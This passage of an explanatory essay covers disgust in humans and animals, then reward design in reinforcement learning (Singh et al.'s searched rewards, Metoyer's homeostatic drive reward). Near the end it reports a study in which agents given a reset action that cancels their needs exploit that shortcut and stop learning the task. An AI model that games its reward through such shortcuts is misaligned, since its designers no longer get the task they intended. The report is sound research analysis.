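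Some of this variation could occur even if everyone had the same aversion. Like the farmer shovelling manure, a woman who shapes dung into cakes may dislike the smell but do it anyway because she needs the fuel. Dried dung also gives off weaker cues than fresh dung because it is less smelly and less wet. Neither point explains surströmming, because people enjoy it and its smell is very strong when they open the tin.

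Signs of bacteria are an unreliable guide to whether fermented food is safe. A sour taste may indicate large numbers of bacteria, but the lactic acid in yoghurt and sauerkraut helps keep out more dangerous microbes. A person who rejected everything that tasted or smelled of bacteria would therefore miss some of the safest stored food available. Selection could have favoured people who learned which fermented foods their neighbours ate without falling ill, and came to like them.

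Parents are a better-studied case, because they all have to deal with faeces and seldom decide whether to have children on that basis. Mothers find the faeces of their own infants less disgusting than those of other infants. Huang, Dalmaijer‐Denning and colleagues (2026), in *Parents Develop Long‐Term Disgust Habituation*, examined whether the effect extends beyond the faeces of parents' own infants. They showed pairs of pictures, each pair for ten seconds, to 99 parents and 50 people without children. One picture was neutral, and the other showed a soiled nappy, adult faeces or vomit. The screen was blurred except for a small window that followed the cursor, so they could measure how long each person looked at each picture.

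People without children avoided the disgusting pictures. Parents whose youngest child had started solid food showed almost no avoidance, even of vomit and adult faeces. Parents who no longer changed nappies were no different from those who still did, so the reduced avoidance seems to last. Kinship alone cannot explain these results, because none of the pictures showed nappies from the parents' own children.

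Parents of babies who drank only milk avoided the pictures at least as much as people without children did, even if they also had older children. Yet 20 of these 28 parents were changing six or more nappies a day. Huang and colleagues suggest that disgust may return to protect a young infant from illness, but they made this guess after the result surprised them, and they had not preregistered the study. Edwin Dalmaijer, who led the research, also cautions in El País' *Tener hijos inmuniza contra el asco* (2026) that 28 parents are too few for firm conclusions.

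The study compared different parents at one time rather than following the same parents as their children grew, but it still counts against the idea that disgust cannot change. Huang and colleagues also cite experiments in which hours of exposure, even with payment, did not reduce people's avoidance. Disgust evidently changes much more slowly than an ordinary opinion about what is dangerous.

### Calibration and how to test it

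Defenders of evolved design can reply that the design includes a way of adjusting to local conditions. Tybur and colleagues' model has inputs for such conditions, and Cepon-Robins and colleagues interpret the Shuar results this way. Blackwell says in Washington State University's *A healthy sense of disgust can prevent sickness* (2021) that disgust varied with how easily people could avoid certain things. Disgust at river water, for example, is not much use to people who have nothing else to drink.

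The equation for the expected value of contact shows how this would work. Suppose K is again 50. In a household by the river, some contact carries a 0.2 chance of infection but brings a benefit of 12, because there is no alternative, so E is 2. In a household near the road, the chance is only 0.1, but the benefit is just 1, because there is clean tap water, so E is −4. Although its risk is lower, the household near the road should feel more disgust, as the Shuar near the market economy did.

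Some researchers predict that people should feel more disgust where there is more disease, because avoidance prevents more infections there. In *Why do people vary in disgust?*, Tybur, Çınar and colleagues (2018) consider this explanation along with the possibilities that people differ because of general anxiety or because they copied their parents. In a survey of 11,501 people in 30 nations, a country's historical burden of disease did not significantly predict pathogen disgust. In *The evolution of disgust for pathogen detection and avoidance*, Hlay, Albert and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers also need to look at the risk people currently face, which can differ from the risk they perceive.

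The COVID-19 pandemic quickly changed people's current risk of infection. *Disgust Sensitivity Among Women During the COVID-19 Outbreak* compared women tested before the pandemic with a similar group tested during it. The second group found photographs of sources of infection more disgusting, but did not score higher on a standard pathogen disgust questionnaire. The photographs may have been a more sensitive measure. But defenders of calibration should say in advance which measure ought to change, because otherwise an increase on any of them will seem to support the theory.

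Comparisons between places have the same problem. If disgust is higher where there is more disease, a defender of calibration can point to the risk. If it is lower, she can point to the burden of avoiding disease, and if there is no difference, she can say the two cancelled out. To test these explanations, researchers would have to measure both the risk and the burden before they measured disgust. It would count against calibration if households with the same burden but very different risks felt equally disgusted, if people who gained a clean water supply felt no differently about river water years later, or if children's disgust followed their parents' habits even where those habits were unrelated to the local risk.

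Passing these tests would not show that calibration is specific to disgust, because a general learner could also adjust to local risks and drawbacks. Evidence for a specialised system would have to come from an experiment like Cook and Mineka's with monkeys. If the system is specialised, children who see the same look of disgust directed at something slimy and at a flower should learn to avoid the slimy thing more readily, even if both are new to them.

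## Disgust-like responses in other animals

If human disgust evolved to prevent infection, other animals should have similar responses, since they too can fall ill from dung, rotting flesh and sick companions. Many do avoid or reject such things. Biologists can study these disgust-like responses without deciding whether the animals feel disgust, which is much harder to establish.

### The gape of the rat

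A rat that stops drinking a sweet liquid may have come to dislike the taste, or it may still like the taste but expect something bad to follow. The amount it drinks doesn't show which. Harvey Grill and Ralph Norgren developed a better measure in the 1970s, as Grill recounts in *Ingestive Classics* (2014). They ran tiny amounts of liquid through a tube into a rat's mouth, filmed its face and studied the film frame by frame. Rats licked and swallowed sugar. When given quinine above a certain strength, they gaped and made other movements that got the liquid out of their mouths. In a later experiment, described in *The Good and Bad Differentially Encoded within the Subthalamic Nucleus in Rats*, rats gaped about eight times on average after quinine and never after sugar.

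Rats respond this way within days of birth. In *Behavioral displays to gustatory stimuli in newborn rat pups*, experimenters put drops of liquid on the lips of pups in their first four days of life. Judges who did not know which liquid a pup had received found that gaping and head movements were the best signs that it was quinine.

A rat can also learn to gape at a taste it used to like, as Miller's rats did with saccharin. Grill and Norgren found that once rats had connected sugar with an injection of lithium, they responded to sugar just as they did to quinine. In 1983 Grill and three colleagues, including Marcia Pelchat and Paul Rozin, let rats taste sugar and then gave each rat lithium, a shock to the feet, or lactose, which adult rats cannot digest and which gives them cramps. All three groups later avoided sugar to about the same extent, but only the lithium group gaped at it. Rats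 can therefore learn to avoid a taste because of shock, although Garcia and Koelling's results suggest that they find this harder than learning to avoid one because of illness.

People show a similar difference. Pelchat and Rozin found that people came to dislike the taste of a food that had made them nauseous. If it had given them cramps or wind, they ate less of it but still liked the taste.

The 1983 experiment had a weakness because the rats given lactose drank it and so controlled their own dose. In *Conditioned taste aversion versus avoidance*, Schier, Hyde and Spector (2019) gave every rat the same saccharin solution to drink and then infused another substance into its gut.

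| Infusion after saccharin | Later drinking of saccharin | Gaping and similar movements |
|---|---|---|
| High dose of lithium | Stopped after one pairing | Large increase |
| Medium dose of lithium | Stopped after about three pairings | No significant increase |
| Lactose | Mostly stopped, after about four pairings | No change |
| Salt water | Increased | No change |

In a second experiment, rats that had received the high dose of lithium also worked less for a sip of saccharin than the salt-water group did, while the lactose rats showed no significant drop. Avoiding a taste is evidently different from finding it revolting. But the medium dose, which Schier and colleagues tested on only a few rats, produced avoidance without gaping, so the severity of the illness may matter as well as the kind.

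The gape seems to be a sign of nausea. Rats cannot vomit, but *Cannabinoids As Potential Treatment for Chemotherapy-Induced Nausea and Vomiting* notes that only drugs that cause vomiting in other animals make rats gape at a taste, and that anti-nausea drugs prevent the gaping. Rats also gape when they return to a place where they felt ill, which dislike of a taste cannot explain.

The gape's connection to feeling is less clear. In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, Grill and Norgren studied rats whose forebrains they had disconnected from the rest of the brain. These rats still accepted and rejected tastes with the normal movements, and when hungry they swallowed a taste they had rejected when full. But they did not learn to reject a taste that had made them ill. The lower brainstem can therefore produce a gape without the parts of the brain that many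 scientists associate with conscious feeling.

### Worms that learn which bacteria to avoid

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, but it can learn to avoid harmful food. It eats bacteria, and according to *Molecular requirements for C. elegans transgenerational epigenetic inheritance of pathogen avoidance*, about a third of the bacterial species available to it in the wild are *Pseudomonas*, many of which cause disease in worms. Adults may survive only a few days on one strain, PA14, but worms that have never encountered PA14 tend to approach it.

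Akinosho, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *Independent validation of transgenerational inheritance of learned pathogen avoidance in Caenorhabditis elegans*, let worms choose between a spot of PA14 and a spot of their usual laboratory food, *E. coli*. A chemical on each spot paralysed the worms on arrival, so the experimenters could count first choices. They scored the choices with the same kind of index as for the mosquito eggs, here positive when more worms choose *E. coli* and negative when more choose PA14. Inexperienced worms scored about −0.4, meaning that roughly 70 per cent chose the harmful bacteria. After 24 hours on PA14, worms had learned to prefer *E. coli*, but *Behavioral adaptations of Caenorhabditis elegans against pathogenic threats* reports that trained worms are attracted to PA14 again after about an hour.

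The initial attraction may occur because worms cannot distinguish harmful *Pseudomonas* from nutritious kinds. Gainey, Shubin and Hunter (2025), in *Reported transgenerational responses to Pseudomonas aeruginosa in Caenorhabditis elegans are not robust*, suggest instead that the worms are avoiding the *E. coli* they have just been eating, which is itself mildly harmful to them. If so, the worms never had a built-in liking for PA14.

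Researchers also disagree about whether worms pass on what they learn. Akinosho and colleagues found a weaker avoidance of PA14 in the trained worms' offspring and in the next generation, neither of which had encountered the bacteria. Gainey and colleagues often found it in the offspring but not reliably in the generation after that. Supporters of the inheritance claim think the paralysing chemical is essential for detecting the effect, but Gainey and colleagues used it in several experiments and still found no effect in the second generation. If the effect is real, a worm can have an aversion that it did not learn itself and that natural selection did not build into its species.

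### Sick companions and fouled grass

Some animals avoid infected members of their own species. Case and Stevenson (2024), in *Evaluating the Presence of Disgust in Animals*, give the example of the Caribbean spiny lobster, which normally shares dens but uses chemical cues to detect and avoid lobsters that carry a contagious virus. Clémence Poirotte and colleagues reported in 2017 that wild mandrills, large African monkeys, gave less grooming to companions with gut parasites that spread through faeces. Mandrills received more grooming after treatment for the parasites, which suggests that the infection itself had led others to groom them less.

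Other social animals tolerate the sick. Andrew MacIntosh, who studies primates and their parasites, said in a Kyoto University release (2023) that rabbits and penguins put up with diseased mates because shared immunity helps the colony survive. That explanation still needs to show how tolerance benefits the individuals that take the risk. *Early-life experience and disease exposure affect pathogen avoidance behaviour in macaques* (Kaufhold, Goguen and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for banded mongooses. They live in such close contact that avoiding a sick companion may hardly reduce their exposure, and they would lose the benefits of its company.

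Mammals that avoid faeces mainly avoid those of their own species, according to Case and Stevenson, presumably because these are the most likely to contain parasites that can infect them. Reindeer, wallabies and small antelopes called dik-diks avoid eating plants contaminated with faeces, and elephants refuse water that contains them. Cattle leave a ring of long grass around each pat in a pasture, even though the dung makes this some of the richest grass in the field. A cow can therefore avoid the same pat that attracts a dung fly.

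### Grapes on faeces

Cécile Sarabian and MacIntosh devised a feeding test for monkeys in which food is placed on real or replica faeces and on a clean surface. Wild Japanese macaques avoided grains of wheat on the faeces but took peanuts, which they value more, from any surface. The formula for the expected value of contact predicts this, since a larger benefit can outweigh the same risk.

Kaufhold and colleagues used a similar test on 54 macaques of several species at a sanctuary in Texas. They offered each monkey two identical pieces of food, usually grape halves. One lay on macaque faeces sealed in clear resin, which looked fresh but had no smell and could not affect the taste of the food. The other lay on either a familiar piece of wood or an unfamiliar, brightly coloured sponge. The monkeys chose the food on the faeces in 30 per cent of trials against the wood and 34 per cent against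 the sponge, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They became more willing to take food from the faeces as the trials went on.

Monkeys raised by their mothers at the sanctuary avoided the faeces more than former pets raised by people did. They may have learned this by watching other macaques. But the former pets may have spent longer in captivity, which could also explain the difference, and the sanctuary's records were too incomplete to separate the two explanations.

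In a second study, Kaufhold and colleagues tested 55 of the sanctuary's Japanese macaques after a viral outbreak had killed several others. The monkeys came from three groups that had experienced the outbreak and one that had not. This time a monkey could take both pieces of food. Monkeys from the affected groups ate the piece on the faeces in 47 per cent of trials, compared with 79 per cent in the unaffected group. The virus spreads mainly through bites and scratches, so the monkeys can't simply have learned that faeces transmit it. Seeing companions sicken and die may have made them warier of contamination in general, much as Tybur and colleagues' theory of calibration would predict for people. However, nobody had tested the monkeys before the outbreak, and with only one unaffected group, the difference could be due to something else about that group.

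The Japanese macaques were also wary of the sponge, an unfamiliar object that put them off almost as much as the faeces did. When the alternative was the sponge, they went to the faeces first in 43 per cent of trials, which is close to chance, compared with 22 per cent when the alternative was wood.

Results from other primates are mixed:

- Sarabian, Ngoubangoye and MacIntosh (2020), in *Divergent strategies in faeces avoidance between two cercopithecoid primates*, found that the sight and smell of faeces made mandrills eat less, whereas long-tailed macaques handled their food more.
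- Chimpanzees showed little reluctance to eat banana from replica faeces. *Avoidance of biological contaminants through sight, smell and touch in chimpanzees* suggests that they were hungry, that banana was worth the risk, or that they could tell the faeces were fake.
- Bonobos preferred a clean slice of apple to a dirty one, but did not reliably distinguish slices coated with faeces from slices coated with soil. They also ate banana that had touched faeces as readily as clean banana, provided the experimenters removed the visible traces in front of them.

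### What counts as disgust

Rozin holds that only humans feel true disgust, because it requires ideas about what a thing is and where it has been. In his view, a rat that gapes at quinine is showing only distaste. Even young children may refuse a drink after an insect has touched it, whereas the bonobos accepted banana once it looked clean.

Curtis regarded human disgust as a version of an ancient system that other animals share. Sarabian, Curtis and McMullan (2018), in *Evolution of pathogen and parasite avoidance behaviours*, point out that parasites and pathogens exert intense selection on all free-living animals. The disease ecologist Vanessa Ezenwa says in The Atlantic's *A ‘Distinctly Human’ Trait That Might Actually Be Universal* (2026) that some version of disgust is "probably universal". However, animals that face the same problem may still solve it by different mechanisms. Case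 and Stevenson accept that human disgust is continuous with disease avoidance in other animals, but think worms, flies and bees probably avoid germs by reflex, without emotion.

Panksepp left disgust out of his seven emotional systems because he considered it a sensory feeling, like the pleasantness of a sweet taste. He thought anyone who counted disgust as a basic emotion would have to count hunger and thirst too. In his view, a gaping rat may feel something very unpleasant, but the feeling has more in common with thirst than with fear.

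Much of this dispute is about how to use the word "disgust", since Rozin and Curtis could agree on everything a rat does and still disagree about whether the word applies. But part of Rozin's claim is testable. He would be wrong if an ape refused food that had once touched faeces but now looked, smelled and tasted clean.

Case and Stevenson propose a series of checks for deciding when an animal's behaviour is likely to be disgust. The animal must be capable of something like nausea. Researchers then look for vomiting, gaping, rejection of contaminated food or avoidance of things that could infect the animal, and try to rule out other causes. In the experiments already described, sealing faeces in resin ruled out a dislike of their taste, and offering a clean but unfamiliar object tested for fear of novelty.

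Wild boar reacted with fight or flight to the carcasses of wolves, their main predator, but not to those of foxes. This suggests that they feared a predator rather than infection, since boar avoiding infection should have reacted to the dead foxes too.

The hardest explanation to rule out is simple avoidance, like that of the rats that learned to avoid sugar because of cramps. Anti-nausea drugs could help, since they prevent gaping in rats. If macaques given such a drug took more grapes from faeces, and their appetite for grapes on clean wood did not change, nausea would probably be part of the reason they normally avoid grapes on faeces.

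Sarabian, MacIntosh and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting disgust and fear in chimpanzees*, tried to separate disgust from fear by their effects on attention. Trained chimpanzees touched the numerals 1 to 9 on a screen in order, and every five trials a picture filled the screen. After repeated exposure, they completed the task about 10 per cent faster with pictures of snakes than with pictures of carcasses. In sessions with the smell of decay or vomit, they became 5 to 6 per cent slower over time than in sessions with water vapour. In an eye-tracking test, the chimpanzees spent 67 per cent of their viewing time on carcasses and 71 per cent on snakes, although the experimenters had expected them to look away from carcasses.

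These results suggest that chimpanzees process carcasses and snakes differently, but the effects were small and few chimpanzees took part. Neither the snake pictures nor the carcass pictures reliably changed the chimpanzees' speed compared with scrambled versions of the same pictures. A chimpanzee might also slow down because a carcass is puzzling.

Case and Stevenson conclude that great apes have a muted form of disgust. In their survey of people who work with apes, one respondent described male chimpanzees recoiling from a female they had wanted to mate with when they saw faeces on her back. Yet respondents also said that apes were generally indifferent to blood and mucus and often groomed sick companions. This may be because apes eat little meat and don't scavenge, so they have less to gain from a revulsion at rotten flesh than human ancestors did. Historical accounts complicate this explanation,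 because people in many small-scale societies ate putrid meat by preference and seldom seem to have fallen ill from it. Case and Stevenson therefore suspect that the strong disgust of modern Westerners is partly a recent product of culture.

### Foxes, vultures, dung beetles and rabbits

Animals that eat carrion or dung also have to avoid infection. Red foxes usually eat the carcasses of hoofed animals quickly, but they tend to avoid those of other carnivores, especially foxes, which are more likely to carry parasites that can infect them. When they do eat one, they often wait days or weeks after finding it, but they wait less if it has already decayed when they find it.

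The formula for the expected value of contact, E = b − pK, shows how a fox could benefit from waiting to eat a dead fox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infection does 100 units of harm. A fresh fox carcass provides 20 units of benefit but carries a 0.3 chance of infection, so E is −10. After rotting for some weeks, the meat provides only 12 units, but many of the parasites have died and the chance of infection has fallen to 0.05, so E is 7. Case and Stevenson interpret the delay as disgust. A fox might also avoid a freshly dead fox because whatever killed it could still be nearby, and that danger would fade with time too.

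Vultures can eat meat that would make many other animals ill because their stomachs are acidic enough to kill many harmful bacteria. In the formula, this acidity lowers p, the chance that swallowing the meat leads to infection, while the meat and its bacteria stay the same. But stomach acid did not protect vultures in South Asia from diclofenac, an anti-inflammatory drug that farmers gave to cattle. Vultures died in enormous numbers after eating the treated cattle, and nothing in their evolutionary past had prepared them to avoid the drug.

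For dung beetles, the more obvious difference is the benefit they get from dung. Adults of many species strain fresh dung and swallow only the finest particles, which include nutritious microbes. Their larvae grow up inside balls of dung that their parents bury, and eat the coarser material. Biologists have isolated an antibacterial substance called coprisin from one species. It may help the beetle live among the bacteria in dung, but insects that never touch dung make similar substances, so it isn't clear that coprisin is a special adaptation to dung.

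Rabbits eat their soft droppings but leave their hard, dry ones on the ground. The soft pellets contain tough plant material that bacteria have broken down in the caecum, a pouch beyond the part of the gut where a rabbit absorbs most of its nutrients. The rabbit therefore eats the pellets straight from its anus and digests them a second time, gaining protein and B vitamins. The pellets carry little risk of a new infection, because any germs in them come from the rabbit's own gut. Great apes also benefit from digesting food twice when they pick seeds out of their own faeces and eat them, since the first passage through the gut softens the husks. The apes in Case and Stevenson's survey otherwise tended to avoid touching faeces.

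All these animals need to avoid infection, but no type of object is bad for all of them. Faeces can be food, a place to raise young or a source of parasites, depending on the animal's digestion, its way of life and whose faeces they are. What is likely to infect an animal depends on the animal, just as what counts as damaging heat does. So even the more plausible claim that every animal should avoid whatever is likely to infect it does not show that stimuli have fixed meanings.

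## Where an artificial agent's reward comes from

A fox and a dung beetle each inherit a nervous system that makes some things attractive and others aversive. An artificial agent inherits no such system, so somebody has to specify what counts as good for it. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, this is done with a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to the agent's situations or actions.

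### One field, three reward functions

At each step the agent receives information about its current state and chooses an action. The world moves to a new state, and the reward function produces a number. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, so as to increase the total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, the total is

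r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose a robot works in a field with only two places, a dung pat and a patch of clean grass. At each step it can stay where it is or cross to the other. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. The table shows the best policy under three invented reward functions.

| Reward function | Best act on the grass | Best act on the pat |
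|---|---|---|
| 1 for each step that ends on the pat | Cross | Stay |
| 1 for each step that ends on the grass | Stay | Cross |
| 1 for each step that ends on the pat, minus 12 for each crossing | Stay | Stay |

In the last row, a robot on the grass would gain 10 from being on the pat but lose 12 getting there, so it does better to stay put for a reward of 0. The field, the sensors and the wheels are the same in all three cases. The robot could learn everything about the field without learning which reward function to have. This is the argument that no learner can get its first values from observation, applied to engineering.

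An artificial agent's reward function plays the same role as an animal's primary values. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. This corresponds to the values an animal learns, such as a person's liking for money.

Diagrams of reinforcement learning usually show reward coming from the environment, just as Skinner's experimenters described food as coming from outside the animal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, call this seriously misleading as an account of animals. Food is outside the animal, but the signal that trains the animal arises inside it, for example in its dopamine system. They therefore divide the learner's environment into external and internal parts and place the source of reward in the internal one. The mathematics is the same wherever the reward comes from, so it cannot explain why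 an agent has one reward function and not another.

### An outer search for the best reward

In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that inherited evaluation networks. These networks scored how good a creature's situation was, and the scores guided what it learned during its life. The networks evolved over generations. Singh and colleagues consider this an early step towards their own work, but say it lacked a theoretical framework.

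Their framework separates reward from fitness. The experimenter chooses a learning agent, a range of environments and a fitness score for whole lifetimes. An outer search then tries many reward functions. For each one, the agent starts from scratch in a sample of environments, learns to increase its reward, and receives a fitness score at the end. The agent never learns from the fitness score itself. The optimal reward function is

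r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

where h is the agent's history when it learns from reward r, F(h) is the fitness of that history, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The outer search corresponds to natural selection and the learning inside it to one animal's lifetime.

In the hungry-thirsty experiment, the agent lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares with some internal walls. Food was always in one corner and water in another, but the corners differed between environments. Eating ended the agent's hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After a drink, thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step.

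Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| Agent's condition | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −0.05 |
| Hungry but not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Just eaten and thirsty | 1.0 |
| Just eaten and not thirsty | 0.5 |

While the agent was hungry, which was nearly all the time, this function gave it 0.04 less reward if it was also thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one also penalised thirst. But some functions penalised thirst so heavily that the agent stayed well watered and ate too little. Under the best function, the agent learned to walk back and forth between food and water. The search had in effect given water a primary value, although water had no fitness value of its own. Each agent still had to learn where the water was.

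The boxes experiment used a similar grid with a box in each of two corners. A closed box held food, but the food escaped unless the agent opened the box and ate at the next step, while the box was half open. In one condition, the boxes were empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions still gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty when a box was half open (−0.01) than in other states (−0.05). The agent spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes and had already learned what to do when the food arrived, whereas agents with a fitness-based reward had to start learning then.

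The best reward also produced a better routine. An open box took ten steps on average to close and refill, and walking to the other box usually took fewer. The agent with the best reward went back and forth between the boxes and ate from both, while agents with the fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one.

### Why the best reward is not fitness

In both experiments the search included reward functions based directly on fitness, so the winning function could not have done worse than those. It did better because the agents had short lives and learned slowly. An agent rewarded only for eating gets no immediate feedback when it drinks, and has to learn from many later meals that drinking helps. A small penalty for thirst provides that immediate feedback.

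Some of the best reward values suited the agents' learning algorithm more than their environment. The agents began by estimating the value of every action as close to zero. If an agent usually gets a slightly negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't, so it keeps trying new ones. A reward of zero for everything except eating doesn't have this effect, which is probably why the simplest fitness-based rewards did so badly.

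Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), tested a different agent with a more severe handicap, a model of the world that left out where it had recently looked. The agent searched three dead-end corridors for a worm that it could detect only from the same square. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other corridors. The agent could plan any number of steps ahead, but because of the gap in its model, it expected worms where it had found them before. Over 10,000 steps, it ate about 1 worm when rewarded only for eating, while an agent that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward, which gave far more weight to doing things the agent had not done recently than to eating, it ate about 409.

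That bonus for neglected actions partly made up for the agent's poor memory. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) compared this agent with one that kept track of which corridors it had already checked. With the best reward, the agent with poor memory ate about two-thirds as many worms per step as the other.

Sorg and colleagues also made the worm visible and varied how many steps ahead the agent could plan. An agent that could not plan moved randomly whatever its reward. One that could plan eight steps ahead, far enough to reach the farthest meal, did as well as possible when rewarded only for eating. The extra reward for neglected actions helped agents between these extremes, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead would have.

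Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about people by the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. If people fully understood how the world works, they could have evolved with the single goal of having as many descendants as possible. Because they don't, it is better for them to value eating and sex directly. This would explain why organisms act on evolved adaptations instead of pursuing fitness itself, at least if brains learn in roughly this way.

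The experiments are limited as evidence about curiosity because the experimenters chose which features a reward function could depend on. They included the time since an action was last taken, expecting it to help. The search could therefore find how much weight to give exploration, but the idea of rewarding exploration came from the experimenters.

In the simulated world, water was worth seeking because thirsty agents could not eat. But the best reward also depended on how the agent learned, because a good enough planner would not need a separate reward for drinking. Two agents with the same needs in the same world can therefore do best with different primary values.

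The environment can also change which rewards evolve. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024), the births and deaths of simulated creatures determined which rewards spread. When food was scarcer or moved from place to place, the creatures evolved smaller rewards for movement. When food was too plentiful, evolution stopped, presumably because creatures with poor rewards survived as easily as those with good ones.

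### Reward as relief from a need

Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed defining primary reward as the fulfilment of physiological needs, and proved that an agent seeking such reward also seeks to keep its body stable. Theories of this kind are called homeostatic, after the processes that keep things like temperature and blood sugar within a safe range.

A simple version appears in Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a preprint by a single author. Each need has a level h, from 0 when it is fully met to 1 when it is most urgent, and a weight w for its importance. The total drive is

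V = Σ (over all needs) w × h²

and the reward at each step is the fall in this drive:

r = V(before) − V(after)

Suppose hunger is the only need, with a weight of 1, and a meal lowers it by 0.4. If hunger starts at 0.9, the reward is 0.9² − 0.5² = 0.56. If it starts at 0.4, the reward is 0.4² − 0² = 0.16. The same meal is worth more than three times as much to the hungrier agent. When hunger grows, the reward is negative.

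This formula makes the worth of food depend on the agent's state, as the worth of salt did for sodium-deprived rats. But it doesn't specify which variables count as needs, what their safe levels are or how much weight each gets. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, observe that in homeostatic theories, evolution determines these for animals, while in AI an engineer supplies the reward function.

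Animals also seek some things that meet no bodily need. Singh and colleagues describe hungry rats that explored an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys that pressed a bar to look out of a window. A designer can account for such behavior by giving the agent a need for new sights, but "need" then covers anything the designer wants the agent to seek, including things its body could not run short of.

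Another problem, according to Hamidi and Deacon, is that some needs act as limits rather than as quantities to maximise. Suppose an animal gains food on each foraging trip but can tolerate the risk of only one trip every two days, on average. Its best policy might be to toss a coin each morning to decide whether to go out. But if every trip earns a fixed reward for food minus a fixed penalty for risk, no choice of the two numbers makes the coin toss better than both going out every day and staying in every day.

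### A searched reward and a shortcut

Metoyer combined the homeostatic formula with an outer search. The agents acted in small grid worlds where they had to find keys, unlock doors and pick things up. They received a reward for completing the task, plus a drive reward based on four needs: to see a new view, pick something up, put something down, and open or close a door or box. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief per event and a rate at which it built up again, so the search covered twelve numbers.

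The evolutionary search tested ten reward functions at a time and shifted towards those that helped agents learn two training tasks. The other search drew its reward functions at random. Each search tried 120 candidates, with three training runs per candidate on each task, for 1,440 runs in all. Metoyer then retested the top three from each search in another 120 runs and kept the best one from each. He had published his plan, including the later tests, before running the searches.

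The final comparison used 20 new agents for each reward on each task. The scores below are success rates averaged over all of training, so an agent that learns sooner scores higher.

| Added reward | Training task: key and door | Training task: unlock and pick up | New task: several doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Winner of random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
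| Winner of evolutionary search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

On the new task, which played no part in the search, the evolutionary winner beat the random winner, the novelty bonus and the task reward alone. This is good evidence that a reward found by search can help with tasks beyond those used to find it, although Metoyer tested only one new task. The hand-designed reward did better still. All 20 agents with that reward mastered the task, compared with 4 of the 20 with the evolutionary winner. On this task, the hand-designed reward rewarded exploring, picking up a key and opening the locked door, but not picking up other objects or opening other doors, so Metoyer had built in his own knowledge of which objects and doors mattered.

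Metoyer then trained new agents on the key-and-door task with the evolutionary winner and an extra action that set every need to zero without penalty. Adding this action lowered the average score from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that mastered the task fell from all 20 to 4. Metoyer had predicted a collapse from the formula.

The prediction follows because rises and falls in drive cancel over an episode, so the total drive reward is the starting drive minus the final drive. For this reward function, the total cannot exceed about 0.64, and a single reset on the first step earns all of it. After that, picking up the key or opening the door earns no drive reward, because the needs for those actions are already at zero and never refill.

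Metoyer did not isolate what went wrong during learning, but this arithmetic suggests an explanation. An untrained agent choosing at random among seven actions will press the reset after about seven steps on average, usually long before it finds the key. Its drives then no longer guide it towards the key and the door. It can still earn the reward for finishing the task, but agents seldom do so without help.

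The agents do not seem to have become fixated on the button. Late in training they pressed it on 8 per cent of steps, less often than they would have by chance. The rest of their behaviour stayed much closer to random than that of agents without the reset. Their score was also lower than the 0.286 scored by agents with no drive reward, but the two groups used different random starting conditions and Metoyer had not planned a statistical test of that difference.

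### Animals and unforeseen rewards

Animals also satisfy evolved drives in ways that selection did not prepare them for. A rat will drink saccharin, which has no usable energy, because it tastes sweet. Singh and colleagues note that animals will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain even when they are not deprived of anything. People's liking for cheap chocolate is a milder example.

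A rat that drinks saccharin stays short of energy, so its hunger will return. Metoyer's reset instead removed the need itself, more like a drug that removed hunger without providing food. An animal given such a drug would still be short of energy and might starve. The simulated agent had no body to harm, so the reset interfered only with the task its designer cared about.

If such a drug had been common in an animal's evolutionary past, selection could have favoured individuals that disliked it or whose hunger was unaffected by it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that evolution dealt with harmful shortcuts mainly by changing the brain's reward function. In the comments on his reply to Silver and Sutton, he gives fear of heights as an example of how evolution shapes learning. An animal can't learn from a fatal fall, but an inherited fear can train it to avoid cliffs of every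 kind.

This protection covers only dangers that ancestors met often enough for selection to act on them. Similarly, Metoyer's search never included a reset action, so it did not select for a reward that could withstand one. He recommends including foreseeable shortcuts in the search environments. That should help with a reset button, but not with shortcuts that nobody has foreseen.

### Can the environment supply the reward?

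Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose that AI agents should get their rewards from the world. They object to training language models mainly on people's opinions of the models' answers. For example, an expert may approve health advice before anybody has tried it. Silver and Sutton call this "prejudgement" and argue that it limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent cannot discover strategies that its raters don't appreciate.

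"Welcome to the Era of Experience" (Silver and Sutton, 2025) proposes "grounded" rewards, which measure the consequences of an agent's actions. A health assistant's reward could combine the user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity. A language tutor's reward could come from exam results, and an agent working on global warming could be rewarded according to carbon dioxide measurements. People's reports also count as grounded if they describe a consequence. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can say whether it was tasty, while an expert who has only read the recipe has to guess.

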